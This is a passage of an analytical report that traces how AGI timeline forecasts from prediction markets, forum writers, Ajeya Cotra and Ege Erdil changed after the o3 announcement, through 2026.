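One series of markets on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money, left out the robotics requirement and defined AGI as AI able to do any intellectual task that a human can. In February 2025, according to Ånestrand, traders put the chance of AGI at 14% for 2025, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029. Their even-odds date was therefore around the start of 2028, more than two years earlier than Metaculus's. Ånestrand attributed the gap to the different criteria, though the two sites also have different users.

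Ånestrand found a 24% chance on Kalshi and a 27% chance on Polymarket, both real-money markets, that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2025. Both were higher than Manifold's 14% chance that AGI would arrive that year, probably because a company can announce AGI for publicity without having built it.

Manifold's market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus criteria for general AI, and its date hardly moved. The expected date was early 2036 in April 2025, and about four months later than that in April 2026. This is weak evidence of stable opinion, because the market had only 23 traders both times. The expected date is also an average, so a small chance of AGI very late in the century pulls it well past the median.

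### The reasons forecasters gave

Few of the reasons forecasters gave directly concern reasoning models. In March 2025, Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* stood at 29%. One trader who bet against it cited the video game Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system, and higher scores in mathematics or coding don't resolve either objection.

By March 2026, the Metaculus question on general AI had 650 comments and a list of factors that members could vote on. Members gave 84 votes to a Chinese war over Taiwan, 52 to strong US regulation of AI companies, 16 to a collapse in AI funding, and 10 to AI agents reliably completing chains of more than 50 steps. The labels for whether each factor would bring AGI forward or delay it appear to be reversed, since a war over Taiwan is labelled as making AGI arrive earlier. None of the top eight factors listed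 mentions o1, o3 or reinforcement learning.

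## First reactions to o3 among forum writers and sceptics of language models

The Metaculus figures show when a crowd moved its dates but include few reasons. Individual writers explained more on LessWrong and on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. A short post titled *o3* appeared on both sites and listed the scores OpenAI had announced. One reader asked the others how their AGI timelines had changed, and the replies ranged from no change to a very large one. Because people chose whether to reply, we can't infer from the threads how common each view was, but we can compare the arguments in them with later events.

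### Whether a rumour can replace a demonstration

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, reported almost no change of view after o3. Ruthenis had "priced it all in" in November 2023, when rumours spread about Q*, an OpenAI project that was supposedly good at mathematics. The rumours suggested a language model combined with a search algorithm, like the ones game-playing programs use to compare possible moves. Ruthenis had been about 95% confident that something like this would work, that it would do extremely well on clearly stated mathematics problems, and that OpenAI would build it, and was unsure only about the timing.

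Another commenter objected that a rumour isn't a demonstration. If a friend's cousin says a coin is biased 80/20 towards heads and you then see it land heads, you should still become somewhat more confident that it is biased. Ruthenis agreed, but answered that someone who already knows the bias is 95/5 learns very little from one more head.

The same demonstration can reasonably change two people's forecasts by different amounts, depending on how sure they already were that the method works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both give AGI a 40% chance by 2030 if the method works and 15% if it doesn't. One is already 95% sure that it works, so their overall estimate is about 39%. A successful demonstration raises it by about one point, to 40%. The other is only 50% sure, so theirs rises from 27.5% to 40%.

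Ruthenis's position is therefore consistent, but it is hard to check. The objector thought o3's results were far outside what forecasters had expected and asked for a public prediction made in advance. Ruthenis had only a private message from 1 December 2023, which gave no probabilities. Ruthenis could also have been sure that the method would work without expecting it to work this well. In the AI Digest survey, people who answered before the announcement had a median FrontierMath forecast of about 10% for the end of 2025, so Ruthenis would have needed much higher expectations than most of them to find o3 unsurprising.

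### More money for larger training runs

Another reply, apparently by Vladimir Nesov, focused more on investment than on o3's abilities. Nesov thought o1 and o3 had made it likely that investors would fund training systems costing $100–200 billion and using about 5 gigawatts of electricity. For comparison, he estimated that the system needed to train the model underlying o3 cost $1.5–5 billion and contained 30,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. This is the price of the whole system, which OpenAI could use for other work after the training run.

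Nesov moved AGI a few years earlier, but only in some possible futures. If a $30 billion system is enough for AGI, extra funding makes little difference, so the change applies to futures where it isn't enough and companies can't afford anything bigger, which could slow progress for years. The effect on an overall forecast depends on how likely those futures are. Someone who gives them a 25% chance and moves AGI four years earlier in each would shift their average date by one year, and perhaps their median by less.

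On 23 December, the LessWrong writer Kaj Sotala asked for the strongest arguments for very short timelines. An answer that also appears to be Nesov's combined the funding argument with one about reinforcement learning. It went roughly like this:

- Most useful work doesn't come as a clearly stated problem with a checkable answer, so AGI has to be good at less well-defined tasks. Language models were slightly capable of these already.
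- Larger training runs would continue to improve them quickly until at least 2026–27, and probably until 2028–29.
- o3 showed that reinforcement learning can give models new strength, instead of just drawing out abilities they had gained in pretraining. It was unclear how far this would spread beyond checkable problems, though larger scale might help.
- Without AGI or an AI company worth something like $10 trillion by about 2029, nobody would pay for a trillion-dollar training system, and growth would slow to the pace of chip improvements.

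Nesov concentrated his probability for AGI's arrival on 2025–2029, with a lower chance per year afterwards, and thought it would probably arrive before 2040. Another commenter largely agreed but considered 2025 unlikely because developers probably still had a couple of tricks to invent. This commenter put a lot of probability on 2026–2030 and spread the rest over decades.

The argument can support a high chance of AGI by 2029 without supporting a very early median. In a later comment, Nesov gave a 10% chance for models trained on 2026 hardware, about 50% for the years 2030–2045 and 20% for later, with a median of about 2034. The 20% after 2045 came partly from the possibility of an internationally coordinated pause. It is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that even 2040 without AGI was unlikely, so he had evidently become less confident that AGI would come soon.

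A reader called teradimich later asked whether this estimate had changed. Nesov replied, probably in early 2026, that he had made no notable update. He put the median at 2032–2033 and the chance of AGI at about 10% a year from 2027 to 2032. He had become more optimistic about reinforcement learning, because even fairly small models could now reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and language models had solved some open technical problems. But he thought the models' uneven abilities still made them less useful than these results suggested.

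The original prediction about hardware was only partly right. By the time of that reply, no single 5-gigawatt system seemed to be planned for 2028–29. But Nvidia had designed its next chips around 8-bit calculations, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones and take less work. Nesov estimated that these chips would do two to four times as much computation per gigawatt as he had expected, so a 2-gigawatt system could stay on the old trend.

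### François Chollet and a reader who had trusted him

One EA Forum reader called the ARC-AGI result "a huge update". This reader had found Chollet's case against language models convincing, mainly because the models kept failing the benchmark he had created to support it. Chollet made that case in a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, which left another commenter in the thread a little more sceptical that AGI was near. A writer who was also sceptical of short timelines summarised the interview at length in *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast*.

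Chollet repeated the argument in ARC Prize's write-up of the o3 test. In his view, an ordinary language model is a store of small programs learned from human text. A prompt retrieves one of them, and the model applies it. The model can become very skilled at tasks like those in its training data, but it can't combine what it knows into a new program for an unfamiliar task. He cited the history of ARC-AGI scores as evidence. Language models took four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, while much cruder programs that tried many possible rules had years earlier scored as high as 50%.

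Chollet thought that the o-series models fixed this weakness. By writing and comparing chains of thought, o3 could put familiar steps together in a new order, and he wrote that people would have to update all their intuitions about AI capabilities. He kept his older claim, and still thought that no amount of extra computing power would have got GPT-4 to these scores. But he had said that progress needed a new idea, and OpenAI seemed to have found one, which weakened the case of anyone who had taken his claim to mean that AGI was far away.

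The EA Forum reader mostly changed their mind about very late dates. They had thought there was a fairly large chance that AGI would be impossible this century, and also a significant chance that it would arrive very soon. After o3, a wait of a hundred years seemed much less plausible to them. When a forecast is spread this widely, such a change can move the median by decades. Suppose someone gives a 35% chance of AGI before 2045, 35% between 2045 and 2100, and 30% for later or never. If they cut the last figure to 10% and scale up the others, their median moves from about 2069 to about 2051, but a 7% chance of AGI by 2030 rises only to 9%.

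Another reader revised their forecast less and kept an AGI date in the 2030s, citing missing abilities such as long-term planning and permanent memory. This reader also wanted to see the method work without clear feedback. The first reader replied that the 2030s still seemed pretty close. The two now disagreed less about AGI than their reactions to o3 suggested, because they had started from such different views.

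Someone else in the thread lost some enthusiasm after learning that o3 had written about 43 million words for each puzzle, over more than a thousand attempts. But most of the result didn't depend on this, according to ARC Prize's figures. o3 solved three-quarters of the puzzles with six attempts each, though that still meant writing about 250,000 words per puzzle. Increasing the number of attempts to 1,024 raised the score by only 12 points and took 5.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for 100 puzzles. Attempts averaged about 56,000 tokens at both settings, so the extra computation went into more attempts, not longer ones.

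On 6 January 2025, Chollet wrote on Bluesky that ARC-AGI-1 was the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He said that passing it showed that a system had some of this ability, but not that it was close to human level. The December write-up had also predicted that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* later reported that o3 scored barely 1–2%, while models without reasoning, such as GPT-4.5, remained at 0%. OpenAI changed the model between December and the release, which may explain some of the shortfall.

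By March 2026, Chollet had moved on to a third version of the benchmark, which tests how efficiently a system learns in completely new environments (Lightcone, *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*, 2026). He was still looking for a different route to AGI. The December write-up and the January post show that o3 changed his view of what the models could do, but they give no year for AGI, so they don't show how far o3 moved his dates.

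### Whether the gains would spread beyond checkable problems

Many of the sceptics on LessWrong thought o3's scores came from a narrow kind of problem. An early commenter in the *o3* thread argued that spending thousands of dollars on a task implied brute force, which works only when correct solutions are easy to recognise. The most impressive jump was on FrontierMath, where trying thousands of candidate solutions should help a lot. Others listed things o3 hadn't shown it could do, such as running a business or learning from its mistakes while in use. One commenter expected AGI to be far off because employers need very reliable workers, and thought AI optimists kept underestimating that need.

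The post's author also qualified the FrontierMath result. About a quarter of the problems were at the level of an undergraduate course or the International Mathematical Olympiad, half at the level of graduate exams, and only a quarter at the level of early research. OpenAI's chart also had a darker bar at about 7%, presumably the score with a single attempt per problem. The headline figure was still far above the previous record, but readers who had thought o3 solved research problems on its first try had reason to partly reverse their update.

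The blogger Scott Alexander asked in the same thread whether longer thinking would help only with problems whose answers a machine can check. He also wondered why producing many answers and picking a good one should work on theorems that many mathematicians had failed to prove. One reply offered a simple model in which each chain of thought has a true quality *Q*, but the AI has only an estimate, *Q* + *e*, where *e* is an error. If the two best chains have qualities of 99.6 and 99.4, an AI with errors of around 0.5 can't tell them apart, but one with errors of around 0.05 reliably picks the better chain.

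Under this model, producing more chains helps only if the AI is good enough at judging them. The commenter guessed that its errors in judging would be tiny in mathematics, somewhat larger in programming and much larger in areas such as business planning. The commenter made up the exact numbers, but the guess fitted what people had noticed about o1, which beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a wide margin in mathematics and by much less elsewhere.

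The same commenter later passed on a rumour that o3 gave the answer its chains had reached most often. Voting this way doesn't require judging the quality of the answers. If 10% of the chains are right and the most common wrong answer accounts for 6%, a vote among 1,024 chains almost always gives the right answer, while a vote among six usually fails. But counting votes requires checking whether two answers are the same, which is easy for a number or an ARC-AGI grid and much harder for an essay. The rumour therefore gave little reason to expect similar gains in less well-defined work.

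In March, Ruthenis (2025) turned this kind of doubt into a full forecast in *A Bear Case*. Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would not meaningfully generalise beyond easily checked problems. It would make language models into reliable tools for some fixed tasks, but they would fail outside them. AGI would need a different approach, perhaps only a small change to existing models. Ruthenis guessed that this would come between 2030 and 2040, and later in the discussion gave about a 20% chance that someone could build a self-improving system out of existing methods.

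Another commenter narrowed the disagreement to whether AI was getting better at staying on track through long projects. Ruthenis expected only slow progress on this, because reasoning models seemed to have a fixed limit on how far they could reason productively, and each extension of that limit might need steeply more computation.

METR's time horizon is a partial test of Ruthenis's argument. o3's horizon was under two hours, and by May 2026 METR was struggling to measure horizons above 16 hours. That is much faster growth than we would expect from his argument. But *A Bear Case* had already objected that METR's tasks are much cleaner than real work, and longer horizons on the same kind of task don't address that objection.

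The predictions about mathematics were less accurate. Ruthenis mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, but thought it might take years. The best score that year was about 41%, though by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the hardest tier. Ruthenis also doubted that longer chains of thought would lead to AI "solving" mathematics, and added that if they did, the other predictions might no longer hold. AI has made enough progress in mathematics for that caveat to matter. It would be unreasonable to keep the 5–15 year estimate just because progress elsewhere is harder to measure.

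### Whether reasoning models could improve themselves

At the end of 2024, John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on the theory of AI alignment, wrote that his timelines had split further into two scenarios. These depended on whether models like o1 and o3 would reach "criticality", the ability to improve themselves without human help and in more than narrow ways. His best guess was that they wouldn't, and that people were far too excited about them. In that case, AGI would need one more breakthrough as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and he thought about ten years was a reasonable estimate. If he was wrong, criticality was probably two or three years away.

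Summarising this forecast as "about ten years" would be misleading. Someone who gives the slow scenario a 55% chance has a median near its early end, but lowering that chance to 45% moves the median into the fast scenario, several years earlier. Wentworth said he wasn't very confident in his guess, so fairly modest evidence could have moved his median a long way.

Wentworth also made a prediction that people could check sooner. In the slow scenario, he expected an "AI winter", a collapse in enthusiasm and funding, within the next year or so. None came in 2025, and the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold. By his own reasoning, the absence of a winter was evidence for shorter timelines. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose he had given the slow scenario a 60% chance, and a winter in 2025 a 60% chance in the slow scenario and no chance in the fast one.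 A year without a winter should then have lowered his probability of the slow scenario to about 38%.

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) gave no new date. A reader asked how his timelines had changed and suggested an intermediate scenario with about five years left before criticality, but no reply had appeared by June 2026. Wentworth wrote that his team would keep working on basic theory until very late. He thought people would still need to understand the subject well enough to recognise real progress, even if timelines were short and AI did some of the research. His unchanged research plan therefore isn't good evidence that his dates stayed the same.

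In January 2025, the writer Gwern Branwen gave a well-known description of the fast scenario. He suggested that people at OpenAI might believe they had crossed the threshold, and that o4 or o5 could automate AI research and finish the remaining work. As evidence, he cited steadily rising results and Sam Altman's increasingly confident statements. Ruthenis told readers alarmed by the comment to undo at least part of their timeline updates, and called following such excitement about OpenAI on Twitter a complete waste of time. A chief executive's statements are weak evidence when the company benefits from investors believing them.

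The slow release of o3 and the results of GPT-5 later gave forecasters better evidence. In *GPT-5* (2025), Peter Wildeford recalled that o3's December scores had been shocking and had made extremely rapid progress during 2025 seem possible. But the public release was slow and, in his view, underwhelming compared with the demonstration. When GPT-5 brought only gradual improvements, Wildeford concluded that reinforcement learning could not be scaling up as fast as some people had feared. His median date for AGI stayed at 2033.

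Wildeford's forecast of GPT-5's time horizon supports the claim that progress was on trend. He predicted 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. But "ruled out" is still too strong for the fast scenario. Wildeford suspected that OpenAI had built GPT-5 on a smaller and faster model than GPT-4.5, and thought the company had prioritised speed, cost and ease of use. A company could do this for hundreds of millions of mostly non-paying users while making faster progress on models it did not release.

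One of his readers argued that even an on-trend result should have moved the median slightly later. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, its average is later than its median. If GPT-5 reduces the uncertainty but leaves the average alone, the two should move closer together. For a lognormal distribution, a common choice for waiting times, the relationship is:

median = mean · e^(−σ²/2)

If the average wait stays at 12 years, reducing the spread, σ, from 1 to 0.8 raises the median from 7.3 to 8.7 years. But the average doesn't have to stay fixed after an on-trend result. A forecaster could just as reasonably keep the median and move the average earlier, so Wildeford wasn't wrong to leave 2033 unchanged.

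After GPT-5, Wildeford almost doubled his revenue forecast without moving his AGI date, because he thought the models were already clever enough for many uses. He thought speed, price and reliability were now holding businesses back more than intelligence was. At the start of 2025, forecasters had expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach about $17 billion in combined annualised revenue by December. Wildeford's new forecast was $32 billion, close to the eventual $30.4 billion.

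## Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil: revising a 2023 debate in January 2025

Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil had published detailed forecasts before o3. Most of the people in those threads hadn't, so it is hard to measure how much they changed their minds. In November 2023, Habryka, who runs LessWrong, brought Cotra and Erdil together with Daniel Kokotajlo for *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written debate on the site. All three gave a median date for the same milestone, and in January 2025 they returned to the comments to explain how their views had changed.

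### The 2023 dialogue

The milestone was AI that could replace 99% of the jobs people then did fully remotely, whether or not employers had replaced anyone.

| Forecaster | Employer at the time | Median wait | Approximate year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI | 4 years | 2027 |
| Cotra | Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation | 13 years | 2036–37 |
| Erdil | Epoch AI | 40 years | 2063–65 |

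Cotra and Kokotajlo both based their forecasts on estimates of how much computation it would take to train a system that could do these jobs, and when a company would have that much. Kokotajlo's estimate of the computation needed was lower, and he expected AI to speed up its own development soon. Cotra found his scenario plausible but gave it about half the probability he did. She expected delays because models were poor at learning new things on the job and at handling unusual inputs, and because useful products kept arriving later than she expected. The products of 2023 were roughly what she had pictured for 2021.

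Erdil gave this approach a 50% chance of capturing most of what mattered. If it did, he would more or less agree with Cotra. If it didn't, he expected AGI to take much longer, because he saw no other clear route to it. He therefore put a one-in-three chance on AGI being more than 75 years away and a one-in-five chance on it being more than 175 years away.

Kokotajlo also described a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives in late 2026, and all three wrote down how each stage of it would change their probability of AGI by 2027.

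| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a better model that can also use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Autumn 2024: the model becomes a popular general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a bigger model plays some games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Autumn 2025: an assistant that keeps learning roughly doubles AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
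| 5. Early 2026: AI does nearly all the research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

The differences are clearest in odds, the chance of AGI by 2027 divided by the chance of no AGI by then. Over the first four stages, Cotra's odds rise about twelvefold and Erdil's about sevenfold. At the fifth stage, Erdil's odds rise 44-fold and Cotra's only about twofold. Steadily better assistants would raise Cotra's odds a lot, while Erdil's would rise mostly if he saw AI do a whole job. Erdil added that his odds would rise much less at the fifth stage if the AI could do the research but not the other work of running an AI company.

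A few years later, in the comments on *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo judged that the world had roughly reached stage 4, some months behind the scenario. He had agreed during the debate that the stages were too vague to check strictly.

### Cotra's update and the Cybench objection

In January 2025 Cotra wrote that her timelines had become "substantially shorter". She gave no year, but said they were now similar to those of Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. Greenblatt had just placed himself halfway between her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's, by which he meant the geometric mean. For 13 and 4 years, that is about 7 years. Applying this to the remote-work milestone would move her median from 2036–37 to the early 2030s. This is only a rough estimate, because Cotra and Greenblatt seem to have been discussing a different milestone, about AI speeding up AI research.

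Cotra's main reason was that AI agents had improved faster than she expected. Around the time of the dialogue, she had started a grant programme for new agent benchmarks, with tasks that took experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected the best models to saturate these benchmarks (get close to the maximum score) in two to three years, which meant during 2026. She based this on MATH, an older competition mathematics benchmark, where models took about a year and a half to get halfway and another year to finish.

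Cotra had therefore expected agents to be halfway to saturating the benchmarks by the end of 2024, reliably doing moderately difficult 30-minute tasks but struggling with anything over an hour. But the results on RE-Bench, Cybench, SWE-bench Verified and several biology benchmarks convinced her that agents could already do self-contained programming tasks that took experts several hours. She now expected saturation by early 2025, one to one and a half years after the start of the programme instead of two to three.

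She did not mention o1 or o3 by name. Reasoning models had contributed to some of the scores, but her argument was about how long a task agents could complete, regardless of how they were trained.

Another commenter objected that Cybench was evidence against her claim. Its creators rate each task by how long the first human team took to solve it in a real hacking competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. When the US and British AI safety institutes tested o1 and other models, the models failed all ten attempts at almost every task with a first-solve time above 40 minutes. (The institutes did not test o3.)

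The reply was that these times come from the fastest professional teams, and ordinary security staff would take much longer. The objector doubted that ordinary staff would need several hours for a task first solved in 20 to 40 minutes, having heard that the best professionals don't bother with competitions. One person who disagreed with the objector pointed out that in competitive programming the typical competitor is better than the typical software engineer. Another thought competitors save time with tricks such as stored code and knowledge of common puzzle types, which someone with more general expertise wouldn't have ready.

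For a 30-minute task to count as "multiple hours", ordinary professionals would have to be at least four times slower than the winning team. They could be, since METR's outside contractors were at least that much slower than its own staff, though the contractors also knew the code less well. But nobody in the thread had timed ordinary professionals on Cybench, so the benchmark supports Cotra's claim only if we assume they would be that slow.

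RE-Bench has a similar problem, because Claude's score there was the best of many short attempts. Cotra acknowledged that agents worked in a more "one-shot" way than people do.

Cotra's 2023 expectation has held up better than her January 2025 revision. Another commenter recalled that METR put the 50% time horizon at about 40 minutes in early 2025, close to her original prediction. At the end of 2025, scores on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified were only just above 80%. The longest time horizon by then was 4 hours 49 minutes, so tasks of a few hours were becoming routine roughly when she had expected in 2023. The benchmark evidence for her large update was therefore weaker than it seemed in January 2025.

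### What kept Cotra from going further

Cotra also gave a reason for longer timelines. She had expected that by the time agents could handle half-hour coding tasks, there would be a working product that could book flights, reserve restaurants and do simple shopping. Agents could now do the coding, but they were still useless to her. Her programmer friends were getting real value from them on tasks that would have taken a few minutes to an hour. She heard of productivity gains of around 5% to 30%, and a jump to tenfold within a couple of years seemed somewhat aggressive to her.

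How much this matters depends on how someone expects AI to develop. Most people assume that a technology becomes slightly useful to them, then very useful, and only much later powerful enough to be dangerous. On that view, a world on course for superintelligence in 2027 should have had good personal assistants in 2024. Kokotajlo put little weight on that view because he expected AI companies to automate their own research first. Cotra was somewhere in between. She wrote that if good assistants had also arrived, her timelines would have been as short as his.

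She also said her intuitions were closer to those of Steve Newman, who had responded to the original debate. Newman had argued that language models lacked the long-term memory they would need for a week-long software project, as well as the ability to explore, notice mistakes and change course. He thought workarounds such as looking up stored notes would be too rigid for messy work.

Even so, Cotra now deferred heavily to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood, because they knew the theoretical arguments and used the latest agents every day. Employees of AI companies had even more experience with the models, but she thought they considered the arguments less carefully, and some had predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025. Her new date was partly based on Greenblatt's views, so the two aren't fully independent examples of forecasters shortening their timelines that winter.

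### Why Erdil moved less

Erdil also thought AI had progressed faster than he expected. His median forecast for automating all remote work went from 40 years away to 30, or from about 2064 to 2055. Revenue was the surprise that mattered most to him. In 2023 he had thought a leading AI company might earn about $30 billion a year after ten years, but by January 2025, simply extending the revenue trend put that in 2026. He had also expected AI to take five years to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it took less than two.

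Both were happening two to three times faster than Erdil had predicted. If he had applied the same factor to his whole forecast, the 40 years would have shrunk to between 13 and 20, close to Cotra's original median. He didn't because he thought progress in agency, planning and keeping track of a long task was still roughly on trend.

Cotra had looked at much the same agents and concluded that they were improving twice as fast as she had expected. Both statements can be true, since one compares progress with its past pace and the other compares it with her prediction. The time horizon had been doubling about every seven months for years, so a result on that trend would still surprise someone who had expected slower doubling.

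They also disagreed about which abilities AGI would need. In the 2023 dialogue, neither expected that within a few years models would be nearly as good as people at learning unfamiliar skills. Cotra thought AI could transform its own development anyway, because companies could train it directly on engineering. She compared this to a grizzly bear, which is born with an instinct for catching salmon and can do it well without being a general learner. She therefore sees an agent that completes long programming tasks as direct evidence that the transformation is coming, while Erdil sees it as progress on one of many skills that a remote worker needs.

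In early 2025, Erdil and Barnett discussed Erdil's reasons in a podcast, *Disagreements on AGI timelines*. Mathematicians earn a tiny share of all wages, so automating mathematics would have little direct effect on the economy. Science depends on mathematics, but also on many other things that would hold it back. Erdil thought mathematics impressed people because few humans are good at it, and that they overlooked the ordinary competence almost every job requires.

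He also argued that ordinary competence should be harder to automate, using a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for computers, and the reverse. Human chess players vary enormously in skill. Chess computers needed about 100,000 times more computation, counting better software as well as hardware, to go from the level of a decent club player to that of a world champion. Evolution evidently never made people efficient at chess, so machines overtook them comparatively easily. People vary much less in how well they use their hands, which suggests that evolution has already optimised this ability and that it will be hard for machines to match.

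Erdil's example of weak agency was Claude playing the video game Pokémon. The model had been trained on many guides and could have told a stuck player what to do, yet it took about three days to get out of one cave. He therefore doubted that knowledge and reasoning would lead to competent action without further advances.

The Pokémon example is a good illustration, but it doesn't show how fast agents were improving. Erdil said there was no clear trend in agency that he could extrapolate. METR tried to provide one with its time horizon measure, published that March.

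### Cotra's predictions for 2025 and 2026

On 13 December 2024, a few weeks before her January comment, Cotra entered her forecasts in the AI Digest survey. She scored them in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found that she had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 beat her forecast a week after she entered it. She had expected revenue to roughly triple, which was much too low, as were most other respondents' forecasts.

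In January 2025, Cotra shortened her timelines because benchmark scores were rising quickly, but she didn't shorten them further because AI was slow to become useful. During 2025, benchmark scores rose more slowly than expected and AI became useful faster than expected. These two errors partly cancel out for someone who weighs both, as Cotra did. Erdil cared about revenue and little about benchmarks, so the year should have given him a fairly strong reason to shorten his timelines.

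In her new forecasts, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI could do almost all AI research and development by the end of 2026. By this she meant that if the leading AI company fired its entire technical staff, its progress would slow by less than a quarter. She gave a 5% chance of AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, and thought that most likely nothing too crazy would happen that year.

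Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, later explained that such definitions matter because, for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can double or triple the median wait. One possible milestone is the first time that AI can make any progress without people, however slowly. AI hasn't reached that milestone in farming, for example, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle without people.

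Cotra's forecast that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026 looked too low within weeks, when METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on 5 March, she warned that the estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long. Even so, the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably.

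Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. On Planned Obsolescence, she suggested that the measure might stop making sense at that length, because a team can divide a month-long project into parts in a way it can't divide a small bug fix. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might handle projects of any size, with some acting as managers. She doubted that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

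Despite this, she left the chance of fully automated AI research in 2026 at 10%. Other forecasters had told her the figure was a bit high, but the new evidence made her comfortable with it again. She thought AI still lacked research judgement and creativity, and that full automation was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026. But for the first time, she saw no solid trend that ruled out full automation in the current year.

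In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored ten of Cotra's more concrete predictions early, with a lot of help from two AI models. She estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected in January. Mathematics was the furthest ahead, with several systems getting full marks at that summer's Olympiad. Logistics was roughly on schedule. She couldn't find a clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and a 100-guest wedding was still far out of reach. These tasks resemble the flight and restaurant bookings she had missed in January 2025, so the gap between programming and everyday errands had lasted more than a year and a half.

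Cotra didn't automatically raise her probabilities for the more extreme outcomes, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to describe. Such tasks are also easier for AI.

A stronger reason for Cotra to shorten her timelines came in November 2026, from the kind of evidence she had considered most important since the dialogue. METR had investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by values from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

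Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy, though the company had said only that it might do so imminently. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation. She added that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That condition may not hold, because a company can double its pace once and then run short of computing power for experiments, as Erdil expects.

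### Erdil's dates since January 2025

Erdil has shortened his timelines at every step since 2023, though his milestone has varied a little.

| When | Median | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | about 2063–65 | 99% of fully remote jobs |
| January 2025 | about 2055 | all jobs that people can do remotely |
| April 2025 | about 2045 | everything that people can do remotely |
| November 2026 | 2040 | "full automation" |

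The April 2025 date, 2045, comes from Patel's interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, whose title is misleading because 2045 was only 20 years away. Erdil's median had moved ten years in about three months, slightly more than it had moved in the fourteen months before January. He didn't say what had changed, but his forecast was so wide that a small change could have moved the median that far.

That month, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) explained how he arrived at 20 years. He estimated that the world pays about $20 trillion a year for work that people can do remotely, and asked when AI revenue would reach that level, using the chip company Nvidia's sales as a measure. If sales kept growing at the same percentage rate, they would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But fast-growing industries usually slow down, as internet companies did after 2000, so he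 assumed the growth rate would fall by about 30% each time sales doubled.

This assumption makes a big difference. Suppose revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year. At a constant growth rate, the seven doublings take seven years. If the growth rate falls by 30% after each doubling, each one takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, and the total is about 26 years.

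He reached a similar answer by considering computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at tasks such as online research. Erdil expected the advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on harder work, so that AI workers would at first need at least as much computation as the human brains they replaced. By his estimate, spending $10 trillion a year on data centres in 20 years would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. That estimate relies on a very uncertain figure for the brain's computing power.

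Both calculations assume that AI doesn't greatly speed up its own development beforehand. Many people with short timelines expect a software-only singularity, in which AI systems do the research and rapidly improve AI using roughly the computers that already exist. Erdil thought a shortage of computing power and real-world data would stop this, and that a researcher's job was about as hard to automate as other remote jobs. He called these arguments "not very strong", and gave about a 10% chance that software progress would speed up tenfold in this way within a decade. He gave a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years.

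AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, without the slowdown Erdil expected. His method relies mostly on revenue, so that growth was a good reason for him to move his AGI date earlier again. Still, one year can't refute a forecast about decades, and he had based his calculation on Nvidia's revenue rather than AI companies' revenue.

By November 2026 Erdil was working at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reported Erdil's median as 2040. That date may cover physical work too, in which case his date for remote jobs would be even earlier. Erdil now gave a software-only singularity a 10–20% chance within three years. This is a larger change than the move from 2045 to 2040, because the probability per year has at least tripled. Kokotajlo put the chance of a software-only singularity within three years above 50%.

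In the early 2025 podcast, Matthew Barnett asked Erdil why he didn't move his forecast all the way at once if every revision made it shorter. Erdil replied that he hadn't revised it often enough to show a bias. The table now has three revisions, all towards earlier dates. If each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so this is still weak evidence of bias. But a median should drift later as years pass without AGI, which makes the pattern a bit more suspicious.

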